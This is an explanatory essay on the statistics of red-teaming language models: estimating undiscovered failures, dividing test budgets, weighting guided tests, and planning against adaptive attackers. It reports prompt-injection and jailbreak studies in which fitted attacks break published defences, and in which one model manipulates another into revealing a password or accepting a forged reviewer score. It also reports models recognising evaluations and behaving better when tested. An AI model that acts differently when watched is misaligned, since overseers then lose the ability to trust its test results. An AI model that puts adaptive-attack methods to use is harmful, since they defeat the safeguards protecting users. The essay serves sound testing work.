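If five kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent. Five of the 1,000 tests each found a kind of failure that the other 999 didn't, so a test picked at random from the 1,000 has a 0.5 percent chance of being one of them. The next test should have nearly the same chance of revealing a new kind.

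Kinds that have appeared twice are informative too. With f₂ of them, the number of kinds still undiscovered is roughly

f₁² / (2f₂)

though this tends to be too low. If three kinds had appeared exactly twice in the example, about four would remain undiscovered. A further formula that Böhme takes from ecology predicts that another 1,000 tests would reveal about three of the four. By then, the chance of a discovery on the next test would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.15 percent. A team could use such a forecast to decide whether to continue.

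These numbers are rough when there are so few failures. By chance alone, anywhere between two and nine kinds could easily have appeared once instead of five. A general guarantee described in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate for facts that appear once in training data, needs a margin of at least

√(ln(4/γ) / n)

where γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 1,000 tests and γ = 0.05, the margin is 6.6 percentage points, 13 times the estimate itself. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst-case limit, but a team shouldn't treat 0.5 percent as exact.

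The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort the failures. f₁ will be larger if they treat every new wording of a trick as a separate kind than if they group all role-play attacks together.

The source of the tests matters just as much. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people trying out software before release. If each report is a random draw from what users encounter, f₁/n estimates the chance that a user will meet an unknown defect. When a fuzzer generates the tests, f₁/n estimates only the chance that the fuzzer's next input will reveal one. Random tests spread evenly over a red team's grid therefore show how much of the grid is unexplored, which may have little to do with what users ask.

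The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is one only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports. The estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true chance averaged 27.7 percent, but the estimate was below the true value in 47 percent of the simulations.

### Why guided tests break the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same source. But in a guided campaign, earlier results change which tests come next. As a guided fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a particular error rises. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and develops new estimators to deal with it.

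Suppose a red team follows the 1,000 tests from the example with 1,000 guided ones, all in cells where the five rare kinds appeared. If all five appear again and no new kind does, then no kind has appeared exactly once in the 2,000 tests, so the estimate falls to zero. But the team has learned almost nothing about the rest of the grid, where an unguided test still has about the same chance of revealing a new kind.

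Guidance can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If a rule excludes anything similar to an earlier success, most kinds will appear only once, so f₁ will be high even if few kinds remain undiscovered.

In practice, mild guidance may distort the estimates only modestly. Böhme ran AFL, a fuzzer that builds on inputs that reached new parts of a program, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the tests accumulated. But AFL looks for new paths, and a red-teaming rule that returns to whatever has already failed would probably distort the counts more.

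Unguided tests keep the estimate valid even when guided tests run alongside them, as long as the team counts the two separately, selects the unguided tests without using any results, and keeps the model and the judge the same throughout.

### Searching for novelty on purpose

Some methods search for new failures by steering away from old ones or by rewarding only failures not already on record. Whether this finds new kinds of failure depends on how the method defines "new".

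DreamTest, Xu and colleagues' method, predicts step by step what an agent will do from a given starting configuration and how its surroundings will respond. It generates several predicted episodes and averages them into a failure score. A search program then proposes 50 configurations, and the team runs each one in the real simulator. They count a failure as novel if its configuration doesn't match that of any logged failure.

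DreamTest's best version found 14.5 novel failures per run on the parking task, compared with 11.2 for the best competing predictor. On the driving task it found 12.2, compared with 6.8. On the humanoid task it found 21.5, compared with 17.6, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one per run on parking and driving.

Most of these are probably new instances of known kinds of failure. A configuration is a list of 24 or 47 numbers. Two configurations matched only if every number agreed to four decimal places, so moving the car very slightly would have been enough to make a failure "novel". Counting matches as well would have inflated the results. In one version of the driving test, which started its search from logged failures, an average of 36.8 of the 50 configurations failed, but 33 of those were exact repeats of failures in the log.

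Xu and colleagues suggest that the predictor was too accurate for that kind of search. It identified a region where failures were dense, and the search stayed there. With the same search, two less accurate predictors found 5.5 and 6.7 novel failures, compared with DreamTest's 3.8, though the differences could be due to chance. DreamTest did much better when it ranked a fresh pool of random configurations, which is how it found the 12.2. For a red team, this suggests generating a wide range of candidates and using the predictor to choose among them, rather than producing variations on attacks that have already worked.

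The team also grouped the novel failures by how they unfolded, for example by the car's path. On the driving task, the ranking version covered 4.8 groups per run, compared with 1.1 for the version that got stuck. These group counts are better evidence of variety than a count of configurations. But the groups contained only the new failures, so we can't tell from them whether the log already held failures of the same sort. Xu and colleagues treat both measures as stand-ins for distinct faults.

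ProbeLLM comes closer to looking for new kinds of failure. When it explores, it sorts its earlier questions by subject, picks a typical one from each group, and prompts a language model to write a question on a different topic. It then groups the target model's wrong answers using both the question and a description of the error. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Huang and colleagues found 11 groups of failures this way and 2 among its failures on existing benchmarks. When they mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and grouped them again, only a small fraction of the groups contained failures from both.

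Many of these groups are new relative to the benchmarks, but they all consist of wrong answers to questions with known answers. They are mostly a known kind of failure in a new place, such as an unfamiliar topic in spectroscopy. Because the grouping uses the question's text, the same error could also end up in two groups if the questions differ in subject. ProbeLLM could not have found the agent that deleted a test, since its judge only compares an answer with a reference.

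The grouping can also miss rare kinds of failure, because it recognises a kind only when several similar failures lie close together and sets the rest aside as noise. For the five models that Huang and colleagues report, between 32 and 51 percent of the cases were treated as noise. A kind of failure that has appeared exactly once can't form a group, but the Good–Turing estimate uses the number of such kinds. Some of the noise will be flukes or faulty questions, but a person should read it before anyone discards it.

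### Dividing 10,000 tests

A team can combine a predictor with protection against its blind spots by splitting the budget three ways. Take the earlier example in which 100 of 1,000 cells are faulty and the predictor flags 200 cells, 80 of them faulty. Suppose each faulty cell fails 10 percent of the time and the others never fail. With 10,000 tests, the team could run:

- 7,400 guided tests, or 37 in each flagged cell
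- 1,600 minimum-coverage tests, or two in each of the 800 cells that the predictor didn't flag
- 1,000 unguided tests, in cells drawn at random from the whole grid

The next table compares this with putting every test in the flagged cells and with an even split. It shows the average number of faulty cells in which at least one test fails.

| Division of 10,000 tests | Found among the 80 flagged | Found among the 20 missed | Total |
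|---|---|---|---|
| All guided | 79.6 | 0 | 79.6 |
| Three shares | 78.5 | 5.3 | 83.9 |
| Even split | 52.1 | 13.0 | 65.1 |

The guided share loses very few finds, because the last 13 tests on a flagged cell rarely reveal a fault that the earlier tests missed. They would reveal more if faulty cells failed only 5 percent of the time. The fully guided division would then find 73.8 faulty cells and the three-share division would find 71.4, so the team would find two or three fewer faulty cells in exchange for some knowledge of what the predictor misses.

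The unguided share provides that knowledge. On average its 1,000 tests produce 10 failures, 8 of them in flagged cells, which gives an estimated recall of 8/10, or 80 percent. This works because the tests fell on flagged and unflagged cells alike. The guided tests can't measure recall, since all their failures are in flagged cells and would suggest 100 percent however many faults the predictor had missed. (The unguided estimate counts failures rather than cells, so if failure rates varied, cells that fail often would weigh more.)

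Ten failures give a very uncertain estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 49 to 94 percent. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 10 points would take about 60 failures, which would require around 6,000 unguided tests.

The other two shares can help if the team draws its prompts within each cell in the same way throughout and fixes the number of tests in advance. In the example, the unflagged cells get about 2,400 tests in all and produce 6 failures, a rate of 0.25 percent. The flagged cells get about 7,600 tests and produce 304 failures, or 4 percent. At these rates, one test in every cell would produce about 2 failures in the 800 unflagged cells and 8 in the 200 flagged ones. Recall is again 80 percent, but the interval narrows to about 65 to 92 percent. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 6 failures in the unflagged cells, so extra tests there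 would improve the estimate most.

The right size of the unguided share depends on how rare failures are. A tenth of the budget is workable when 1 percent of random tests fail. At 0.1 percent, the same 1,000 tests would produce about one failure, too few for a useful estimate of recall. The team would then need to enlarge the unguided share or pool unguided results from several campaigns against the same version of the model.

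The unguided tests also supply the Good–Turing estimate. If five kinds of failure appear exactly once among their 10 failures, the estimate is the 0.5 percent calculated above. If the guided tests independently found three of those five kinds, then only 2 of the 1,000 unguided tests found a kind that no other test did, and the chance that another unguided test would find a kind new to the whole campaign is about 0.2 percent.

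When an unguided test reveals a new kind of failure, the team will want to run more tests near it, extend the grid and retrain the predictor. Those follow-up tests are guided, so the team should exclude them from the unguided record and from the check on what the guided tests found independently.

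## What changes when attackers or models respond to the testing?

Testing one class of a program doesn't make its bugs move to another, but people who want to misuse an AI model can choose where to attack, and they do best in the areas testers neglected. A team that expects such attackers has to consider how weak its weakest cell is, as well as how many failures it has found.

### Guards, patrols and security games

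Game theorists have worked on this problem for airports, harbours and borders. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) defines a security game as one in which a defender divides limited resources among a set of targets, possibly at random, and an attacker chooses one target. In the common Stackelberg version, the defender commits to a plan and the attacker observes it before choosing.

Suppose one guard protects two gates. If the guard always stands at the same gate, anyone who has watched for a few days will use the other one and succeed every time. If the guard tosses a coin each morning to choose a gate, the attacker knows the odds but not which gate is guarded that day, and the guard stops half of the attacks. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) notes that with real patrols, too, an attacker can work out how often guards visit a target but can't be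 sure whether they will be there at a particular hour.

If one gate matters more than the other, a coin toss is still a poor plan, because the odds have to reflect what each target is worth. Suppose getting through the first gate is worth 3 to the attacker and getting through the second is worth 1. With a coin toss, attacking the first gate yields 1.5 on average and attacking the second yields 0.5, so the attacker will always choose the first. If the guard takes the first gate three days out of four, either attack yields 0.75 on average, and the attacker gains nothing by studying the schedule. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) warns for this reason that an intelligent attacker may exploit a defender who simply rolls the dice.

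Programs based on these games have scheduled dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, fare inspections on the city's metro and Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

An adaptive opponent also changes what counts as a good result. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) distinguishes two goals, maximizing the amount of contraband caught and maximizing the worst-case chance of detection. A red team that counts failures is pursuing the first goal, but it needs to pursue the second against an attacker who picks the weakest point.

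### Three cells and an attacker

The earlier example shows how much the two goals can differ. The team has 30 tests for three cells: insults (θ = 0.5), private addresses (θ = 0.05) and help with a weapon (θ = 0.005). Assume each cell holds one failure, developers repair it as soon as a test exposes it, and all three failures are worth the same to the attacker. The attacker knows the failure rates and how many tests each cell had, but not which failures the team found. The attacker then picks the cell with the best remaining chance of success.

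After n tests, a cell's failure is still there with probability

(1 − θ)ⁿ

An attacker who can keep trying indefinitely will eventually trigger any failure that remains, so the team should minimize the largest of these three probabilities. The best division is (1, 3, 26), which gives the most tests to the cell with the lowest failure rate. A single test halves the chance that the insult failure survives, while 26 tests lower the chance for the weapons failure by only 12 percent. Apart from rounding, each cell gets tests in proportion to 1/r, where r = −ln(1 − θ) as in Bae's formula, so a cell with a tenth of the failure rate needs about ten times as many tests.

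An attacker who gives up after ten attempts succeeds with probability

(1 − θ)ⁿ × (1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰)

The second factor is nearly 100 percent for insults, 40 percent for privacy and 5 percent for weapons. This attacker will probably get nothing from the weapons cell even if the team never tests it. The best division is now (4, 26, 0).

The table gives the attacker's chance of success in whichever cell is best for them.

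| Tests for insults, privacy, weapons | Patient attacker | Attacker with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the most failures (6, 24, 0) | 100% | 12% |
| Even (10, 10, 10) | 95% | 24% |
| Best against a patient attacker (1, 3, 26) | 88% | 50% |
| Best against ten attempts (4, 26, 0) | 100% | 11% |

Allocating tests by likelihood of failure works less well the more attempts an attacker is willing to make. The allocation that finds the most failures is almost ideal against an attacker who stops after ten attempts, but it gives no protection against one who never stops. But a team that prepares for a patient attacker and meets an impatient one leaves the insult failure in place half of the time. With 30 tests, the weapons cell isn't worth testing until the attacker can make nearly 60 attempts.

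These figures are derived from a simple model rather than measured, and some of them change a lot when the assumptions do. The severity of a failure can matter as much as the attacker's patience. If the weapons failure is worth ten times as much as the others, even the ten-attempt attacker will be drawn to it, and the best division becomes (2, 0, 28).

The goals of finding the most failures and limiting a patient attacker's chance of success conflict most when tests are scarce. With 500 tests, the division that finds the most failures is (10, 85, 405), and it leaves the attacker a 13 percent chance. The lowest chance any division can leave is 10 percent, and an even split leaves 43 percent. So with plenty of tests, a good predictor serves both goals quite well.

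The model's assumption that the attacker commits to a single cell favors the team. An attacker who can try all three cells will succeed if any failure remains. The best division against that attacker is (4, 11, 15), which still leaves at least one failure 97 percent of the time.

Choosing the number of tests per cell at random wouldn't help in this example. Each extra test in a cell removes less risk than the one before, so always running three tests does at least as well as running a random number that averages three. Randomness is more useful on a grid of 12,000 cells, where the team has to leave many cells almost untested. If a fixed rule determines which cells those are, anyone who knows the rule can identify them. Picking some of the cells to test at random prevents this. The unguided tests that a team runs to measure recall already provide some of this protection.

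### What attackers gain by learning

The ten-attempt calculation treats every attempt as independent, but an attacker can read each refusal and change approach. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much this helps. In its 21 scenarios, one model tries to manipulate another into breaking a rule of its task, for example by revealing a password. The attacker can see the defender's earlier answers, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles altogether.

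In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of battles, depending on the defender. Within 15 rounds they had succeeded in 7.9 percent of battles against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini, and the rate was still rising when the battles ended. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3 to 19.0 percent.)

Some of that rise would have happened without any learning. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of fifteen independent attempts will succeed 14 percent of the time, which is most of Gemini's figure. A control experiment on three scenarios isolated the effect of learning by giving all attackers 15 attempts but letting only some of them see their earlier attempts. Those attackers won 13 of 36 battles, while the others won none of 36. The experiment was small, but the difference is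 far too large to be chance. A failure rate measured with independent tests can therefore badly understate how often an attacker who learns from earlier attempts would succeed with the same number of attempts.

The averages also understate how often an attacker could succeed by choosing the right scenario. Opus had the lowest overall rate, 7.9 percent, but in a larger follow-up it gave away the password in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In another scenario, the attacker slips a forged reviewer score into an author's reply to get a paper accepted. This worked on Gemini in 26 of 60 battles, on GPT-5.4 in one, and on Opus in none.

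A repair can hinder an attacker who chooses the weakest scenario much less than the average suggests. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Over six scenarios, attack success fell from 41 to 26 percent. The forged-score attack, which had worked in 13 of 45 battles, stopped working, but the password attack worked in 18 of 45 both before and after the change. In the scenario where attackers did best, the published totals imply that wins fell from 33 out of 45 to 28.

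### Defences that had only met old attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did something similar to 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed collection of known attacks or a general search method with little computing time.

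Nasr and colleagues fitted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods that propose prompts, score the results, and use the scores to write better prompts. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences rearrange or mark the text to keep the model on its real task. Fixed attacks from a benchmark had succeeded against these two as little as 1 percent of the time, but the fitted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The team also held a contest with over 500 people. On a selection of the cases, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every case.

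A red team's failure record is also a collection of old attacks. Even if every attack that used to work in a cell fails after a repair, Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who adapts to the repair might still succeed nearly every time. The team should therefore try new attacks designed to get around the repair before lowering the cell's predicted failure rate.

These results assume attackers with large computing resources, though, because the team wanted to know whether attackers could break each defence at all, not how much effort that would take. The team broke the defences by carefully adapting existing attack ideas, so a predictor that scores general attack methods may keep more of its value than one that recognises particular prompts.

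### How often do attackers reuse what already works?

Many people who misuse AI systems probably never adapt their attacks. Copying a published jailbreak takes a minute, and someone who tries a few and gives up is close to the ten-attempt attacker in the model. Past failures are a sensible guide against such people. Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument about filters, which they still consider useful against some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks".

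Old attacks often keep working, at least on the same target. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful battles and replayed them three times against each of the three models. The attacks worked again in 67 percent of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12 percent of trials on the other two. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Attacks that beat a more robust model may usually beat a less robust one too. If so, a team should give more weight to records from robust models.

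Developers know about old attacks too, and train against them. OpenAI retests its models on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. For GPT-6 Astra, it also reports results from Gray Swan, a security company that used 1,810 prompt injections saved from its 2026 contests. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The saved attacks were therefore about two thirds less likely to succeed against the newer model, but an attacker who kept reusing them could still succeed.

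Experiments can test whether old attacks still work, but they can't show how many real attackers rely on them. A developer could estimate that by checking what share of the attacks in its usage logs closely match known prompts. There is some reason to expect a high share. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) observes that attackers may act without studying the defences when information about them is hard to get, and outsiders can't easily see a red team's private test records. However, the most determined attackers are the least likely to be recognised in the logs, so the measured share would overestimate how many attackers rely on known prompts.

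In the three-cell model, the better plan depends on what share of attackers are patient. Suppose some attackers stop after ten attempts and the rest never stop. Fewer attackers then succeed under the division (4, 26, 0) than under (1, 3, 26), unless patient attackers make up more than about three quarters of the total. If every success does the same harm, that is a strong argument for following the predictor. But under (4, 26, 0) the patient attackers all end up in the weapons cell. If a success there does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, and the attackers still go wherever their chances are best, the threshold drops to about one quarter.

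A team can reasonably use past failures to divide its tests among common, moderately harmful kinds of misuse. For the few behaviours where one successful attack would be disastrous, it makes more sense to plan for a patient attacker and ignore how rarely tests have elicited them.

### Models that recognise a test

*Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015) notes that an attacker who can see where the guard is standing will never attack there. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them creates the same difficulty for a red team. Random allocation does not prevent this, because the model may recognise a randomly chosen test as easily as a guided one.

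Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of being tested in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. According to OpenAI, Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence, both for this reason and because it had only a few days for testing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined internal activations and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

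A model's written reasoning can leave out most of its awareness of being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Some evidence suggests that this awareness also affects behaviour. In an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, covert behaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning and decreased when they inserted such remarks.

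If a model never fails a test it recognises, the recorded failure rate is the true rate times the share of tests it doesn't recognise. When that share is the same in every cell, the recorded rates are too low but their order is still right, so a predictor can still guide the tests. The order can be wrong when some cells look more artificial than others. Suppose one cell has a true failure rate of 10 percent and the model recognises 80 percent of its tests, while another has a true rate of 4 percent and the model recognises 10 percent. The recorded rates will be 2 percent and 3.6 percent, and the predictor will rank the safer cell as riskier. Recorded rates can also be too high. OpenAI warns that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment, which would add failures that don't occur in real use.

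More realistic tests reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed past internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of runs, and Astra had 53 percent fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 percent when OpenAI left out tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, so mentioned awareness doesn't explain the improvement. A red team could run the same check on each cell of its failure record, then use more realistic prompts to retest cells where the failure rate is low and the model often recognizes the test.

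## What can guided tests say about how often a model fails?

A model fails more often in guided tests than in ordinary use, because the team aims the tests at the cells where the model is weakest. Suppose ordinary conversations make up 90 percent of use and fail 0.1 percent of the time, while risky ones make up 10 percent of use and fail 5 percent of the time. Users then meet a failure in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 percent of conversations. A team that runs 2,000 tests on the ordinary cell and 8,000 on the risky one will find about 2 ordinary failures and 400 risky ones. The raw failure rate in these tests is 402 in 10,000, or about 4.0 percent, which is nearly seven times the rate users meet.

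The tests measured the failure rate in each cell correctly, so the team can still recover the true overall rate by weighting the two cells by how common they are in use.

### Importance weighting

An importance weight is a cell's share of use divided by its share of the tests. The ordinary cell has 90 percent of use but 20 percent of the tests, so each of its results counts 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times. Each result from the risky cell counts 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 times. The weighted failures add up to 2 × 4.5 + 400 × 0.125 = 59, which is 0.59 percent of the 10,000 tests. The same method works for single prompts. The team can change the odds of picking each prompt as results come in, as long as it records the odds before each test.

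The weighted estimate is right on average, but a few results can dominate it. Each ordinary failure raises the estimate by 0.045 percentage points. If the 2,000 ordinary tests happened to produce five failures instead of two, the estimate would rise to about 0.73 percent.

Judge errors in rarely tested cells distort the weighted estimate even more. A judge that wrongly flagged one ordinary response in 200 would add only about ten failures to the 402 and hardly change the raw rate, but it would add 0.45 percentage points to the weighted estimate, nearly doubling it.

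Every cell also needs some chance of selection. If the team ran all 10,000 tests on the risky cell, it would know that risky conversations contribute 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate but nothing about the other 90 percent of use, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 90.5 percent.

The calculation also requires an estimate of each kind of conversation's share of use. If risky conversations made up 15 percent of use rather than 10, the true rate would be 0.84 percent. A developer can estimate these shares from its logs, but an outside red team usually has to guess.

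### Dividing tests to get the best estimate

A team that wants an accurate failure rate, rather than many failures, can plan for it from the start. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each cell tests in proportion to

w × √(θ(1 − θ))

where w is the cell's share of use. The square root is the standard deviation of a single test result, so cells with less predictable results get more tests. The next table compares three ways of dividing 10,000 tests in the example. The typical error is the standard error of the estimated rate, after weighting where the division needs it.

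| Division of 10,000 tests | Ordinary | Risky | Failures found | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from use | about 9,000 | about 1,000 | 59 | 0.077 |
| Guided | 2,000 | 8,000 | 402 | 0.068 |
| Neyman | 5,660 | 4,340 | 223 | 0.050 |

Random sampling would need about 23,000 tests to match the accuracy of the Neyman division. The guided division is slightly more accurate than random sampling, even though the team chose it for a different purpose, but it puts far too many tests in the risky cell. That cell's failure rate is 50 times the ordinary cell's, but if the two cells had equal shares of use, it should get only about seven times as many tests.

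The formula uses failure rates that the team doesn't know yet, so the team has to start with predicted rates. A cell with a predicted rate of zero would get no tests, so practical versions of the formula set a minimum for every cell.

### When the tests find nothing

If n random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. This is the rule of three. It comes from asking which failure rate would give n clean tests only 5 percent of the time:

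(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

For small θ, the solution is close to 3/n. So if 2,000 random tests produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.15 percent.

The limit applies only to the source of the tests, so if the 2,000 tests were guided, it applies to that mixture of cells and not to ordinary use. The team can infer that ordinary use is safer still only if the predictor found the riskiest cells. A clean result doesn't show that it did, because a bad predictor would also produce one.

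### How many tests can better sampling save?

Several groups have tried to estimate a language model's error rate with fewer tests than random sampling needs. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) studies active testing, in which a surrogate model that takes little compute to run helps choose which test questions people label. Questions on which the surrogate predicts a large error are more likely to be selected, and importance weights correct for this uneven sampling.

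On text-classification tasks such as judging sentiment, the method typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 25 to 50 percent for the same number of labels, with a median of 32 percent in the main comparison. Under random sampling, squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the median gain is equivalent to saving roughly a third of the labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target ten times its size. An older model can also guide tests of a newer one, so a red team may not need a good copy of its target.

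The method did badly in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided tests of a model of the same size on a sentiment dataset. Berrada and colleagues blame a large number of wrong labels in that dataset.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of weighting did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers. The surrogate and the target were often unsure about different questions. If the surrogate gives a question a very low chance of selection and the target then gets it wrong, that one error carries a huge weight.

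Their solution is to weight groups of questions instead of single questions. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then allocates labels among the groups using an approximation of Neyman's formula, with at least one label per group. On four benchmarks, it needed 15 to 28 percent fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy, averaging 22.9 percent fewer. With GPT-5.4 as the target and its smallest version as the surrogate, 22 labelled science questions gave the same accuracy as 30 randomly sampled ones.

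Better predictions would hardly have improved this. In one comparison, the method's squared error averaged 83.7 percent of random sampling's, and dividing the labels according to the target's true variability lowered that only to 82.8 percent. The approximation also keeps the division fairly even by adding a constant of 0.75 to a term that can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another.

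Guided testing can save many more tests when failures are both rare and concentrated. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that are right about 99.999 percent of the time, or "five nines". Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million random tests. The team used school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each problem, and took a majority vote over several answers to each version.

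The errors clustered around particular numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the failures by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The method starts with random versions of a problem, identifies which names and numbers appear in the failures, and makes those more likely to be selected over ten rounds. It then mixes in a share of random versions, between 10 and 50 percent. With a 10 percent share, no result can have a weight above ten. The same random share also helps protect a red team against failures its predictor misses.

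In most set-ups, the method needed less than half as many tests as random sampling for an equally precise estimate. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 16 answers in each vote, it needed 156 times fewer. With four answers in each vote, it needed only 6 percent fewer on the same problem. Voting removes scattered mistakes and leaves those that a particular number causes. A red team can't rely on this, because one harmful answer matters even if the other 15 were refusals. On a problem where the same model failed 2.6 percent of the time and the failures were more spread out, the method didn't reduce the number of tests needed.

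Kim and colleagues also had cases with no failures in a million tests. For these, they give an upper limit of 0.00053 percent on the failure rate. This is higher than the 0.0003 percent from the rule of three because they used a stricter confidence level.

Sequential Bayesian evaluation chooses each test in the light of all the results so far. In Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, the goal is to count how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above some threshold, such as 95 percent. Each prompt starts with a Beta distribution over its possible pass rates, as in Thompson sampling. If γ is the current probability that a prompt is below the threshold, the prompt adds

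γ(1 − γ)

to the variance of the count. A prompt with even odds adds 0.25, and one that is 99 percent certain either way adds only about 0.01. The next test goes to the prompt where it should reduce the variance most. So the tests go to borderline prompts, whereas a rule that hunts for failures would favour the worst ones.

This took 43 to 44 percent fewer responses than an even split on two agent benchmarks, and over 50 percent fewer on a benchmark that compares two chat models. It helped very little on JailbreakBench, the only safety benchmark of the four. GPT-4o-mini behaved the same way on nearly all of the 100 harmful prompts, so there were few borderline cases to concentrate on. A red team testing a well-defended model would probably see little benefit for the same reason.

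### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

An attacker can often make more attempts per request than a tester can. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a method called SABER for estimating the risk at that larger number of attempts. It extrapolates a curve from a small trial, like the forecasts that Jones and colleagues used to choose between prompt generators.

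SABER assumes that success rates vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, and estimates its shape from n attempts on each request. If S(n) is the share of requests for which at least one of n attempts succeeds, then for a larger number N

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α is small if many requests are nearly immune. Suppose 80 percent of requests give way within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts then multiply the remaining 20 percent by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 90 percent.

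SABER's forecasts were more accurate than those made by treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using 159 harmful requests, SABER's forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. If all 100 observed attempts at a request fail, the simpler method gives it a rate of zero and predicts that no further attempt will succeed.

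Unequal numbers of attempts per request made SABER less accurate. Feng and colleagues varied the number at random, from one attempt to twice the average. They didn't test varying it in response to results, as a guided campaign does, so it would be safer to fit the curve to a separate set of tests with the same number of attempts per request. The formula also treats attempts as independent, so it may underestimate the success rate of an attacker who learns from each refusal.

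### Conversations that stop too early

Long conversations create a similar problem, because a conversation that is safe for five turns might have failed at the sixth. Suppose a team starts 1,000 conversations and 30 fail within five turns. It picks 194 of the other 970 at random, one in five, and continues them to 20 turns, and 10 of these fail. Each of those 10 failures should count five times, because the team continued only a fifth of the 970, so the estimate is 30 + 5 × 10 = 80 failures in 1,000, or 8 percent. Treating the conversations stopped after five turns as safe would give 40 in 1,000, or 4 percent, and leaving them out would give 40 in 224, or 18 percent.

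Feldman and Romano's *How many iterations to jailbreak?* (2026) introduced DAPRO, which divides a budget dynamically among such conversations. An earlier method, from *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), sets each prompt's limit in advance. That paper explains that a limit drawn without regard to the prompt works badly because few tests run long enough to show the late failures, and those few receive very large weights.

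Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, adapt the approach to tasks that arrive one at a time. They predict an upper limit on how many steps an agent will need to succeed, and want the limit to hold for 90 percent of tasks. The method runs the agent on each task, up to the limit, with a probability that is chosen for that task and never falls below a fixed minimum. Lowering this minimum from 25 percent to 1 percent makes the main part of the margin for error in their guarantee five times as wide.

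Weighting alone made the limits too cautious on coding, search and instruction-following tasks. Lotan and colleagues got closer to 90 percent by filling in the unseen outcomes with a model's predictions and applying a correction that keeps the average right even if the predictions are wrong. They didn't test attacks, but they suggest using the same method to estimate how many steps an agent takes before it does something unsafe.

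### Finding the most failures may not improve reliability most

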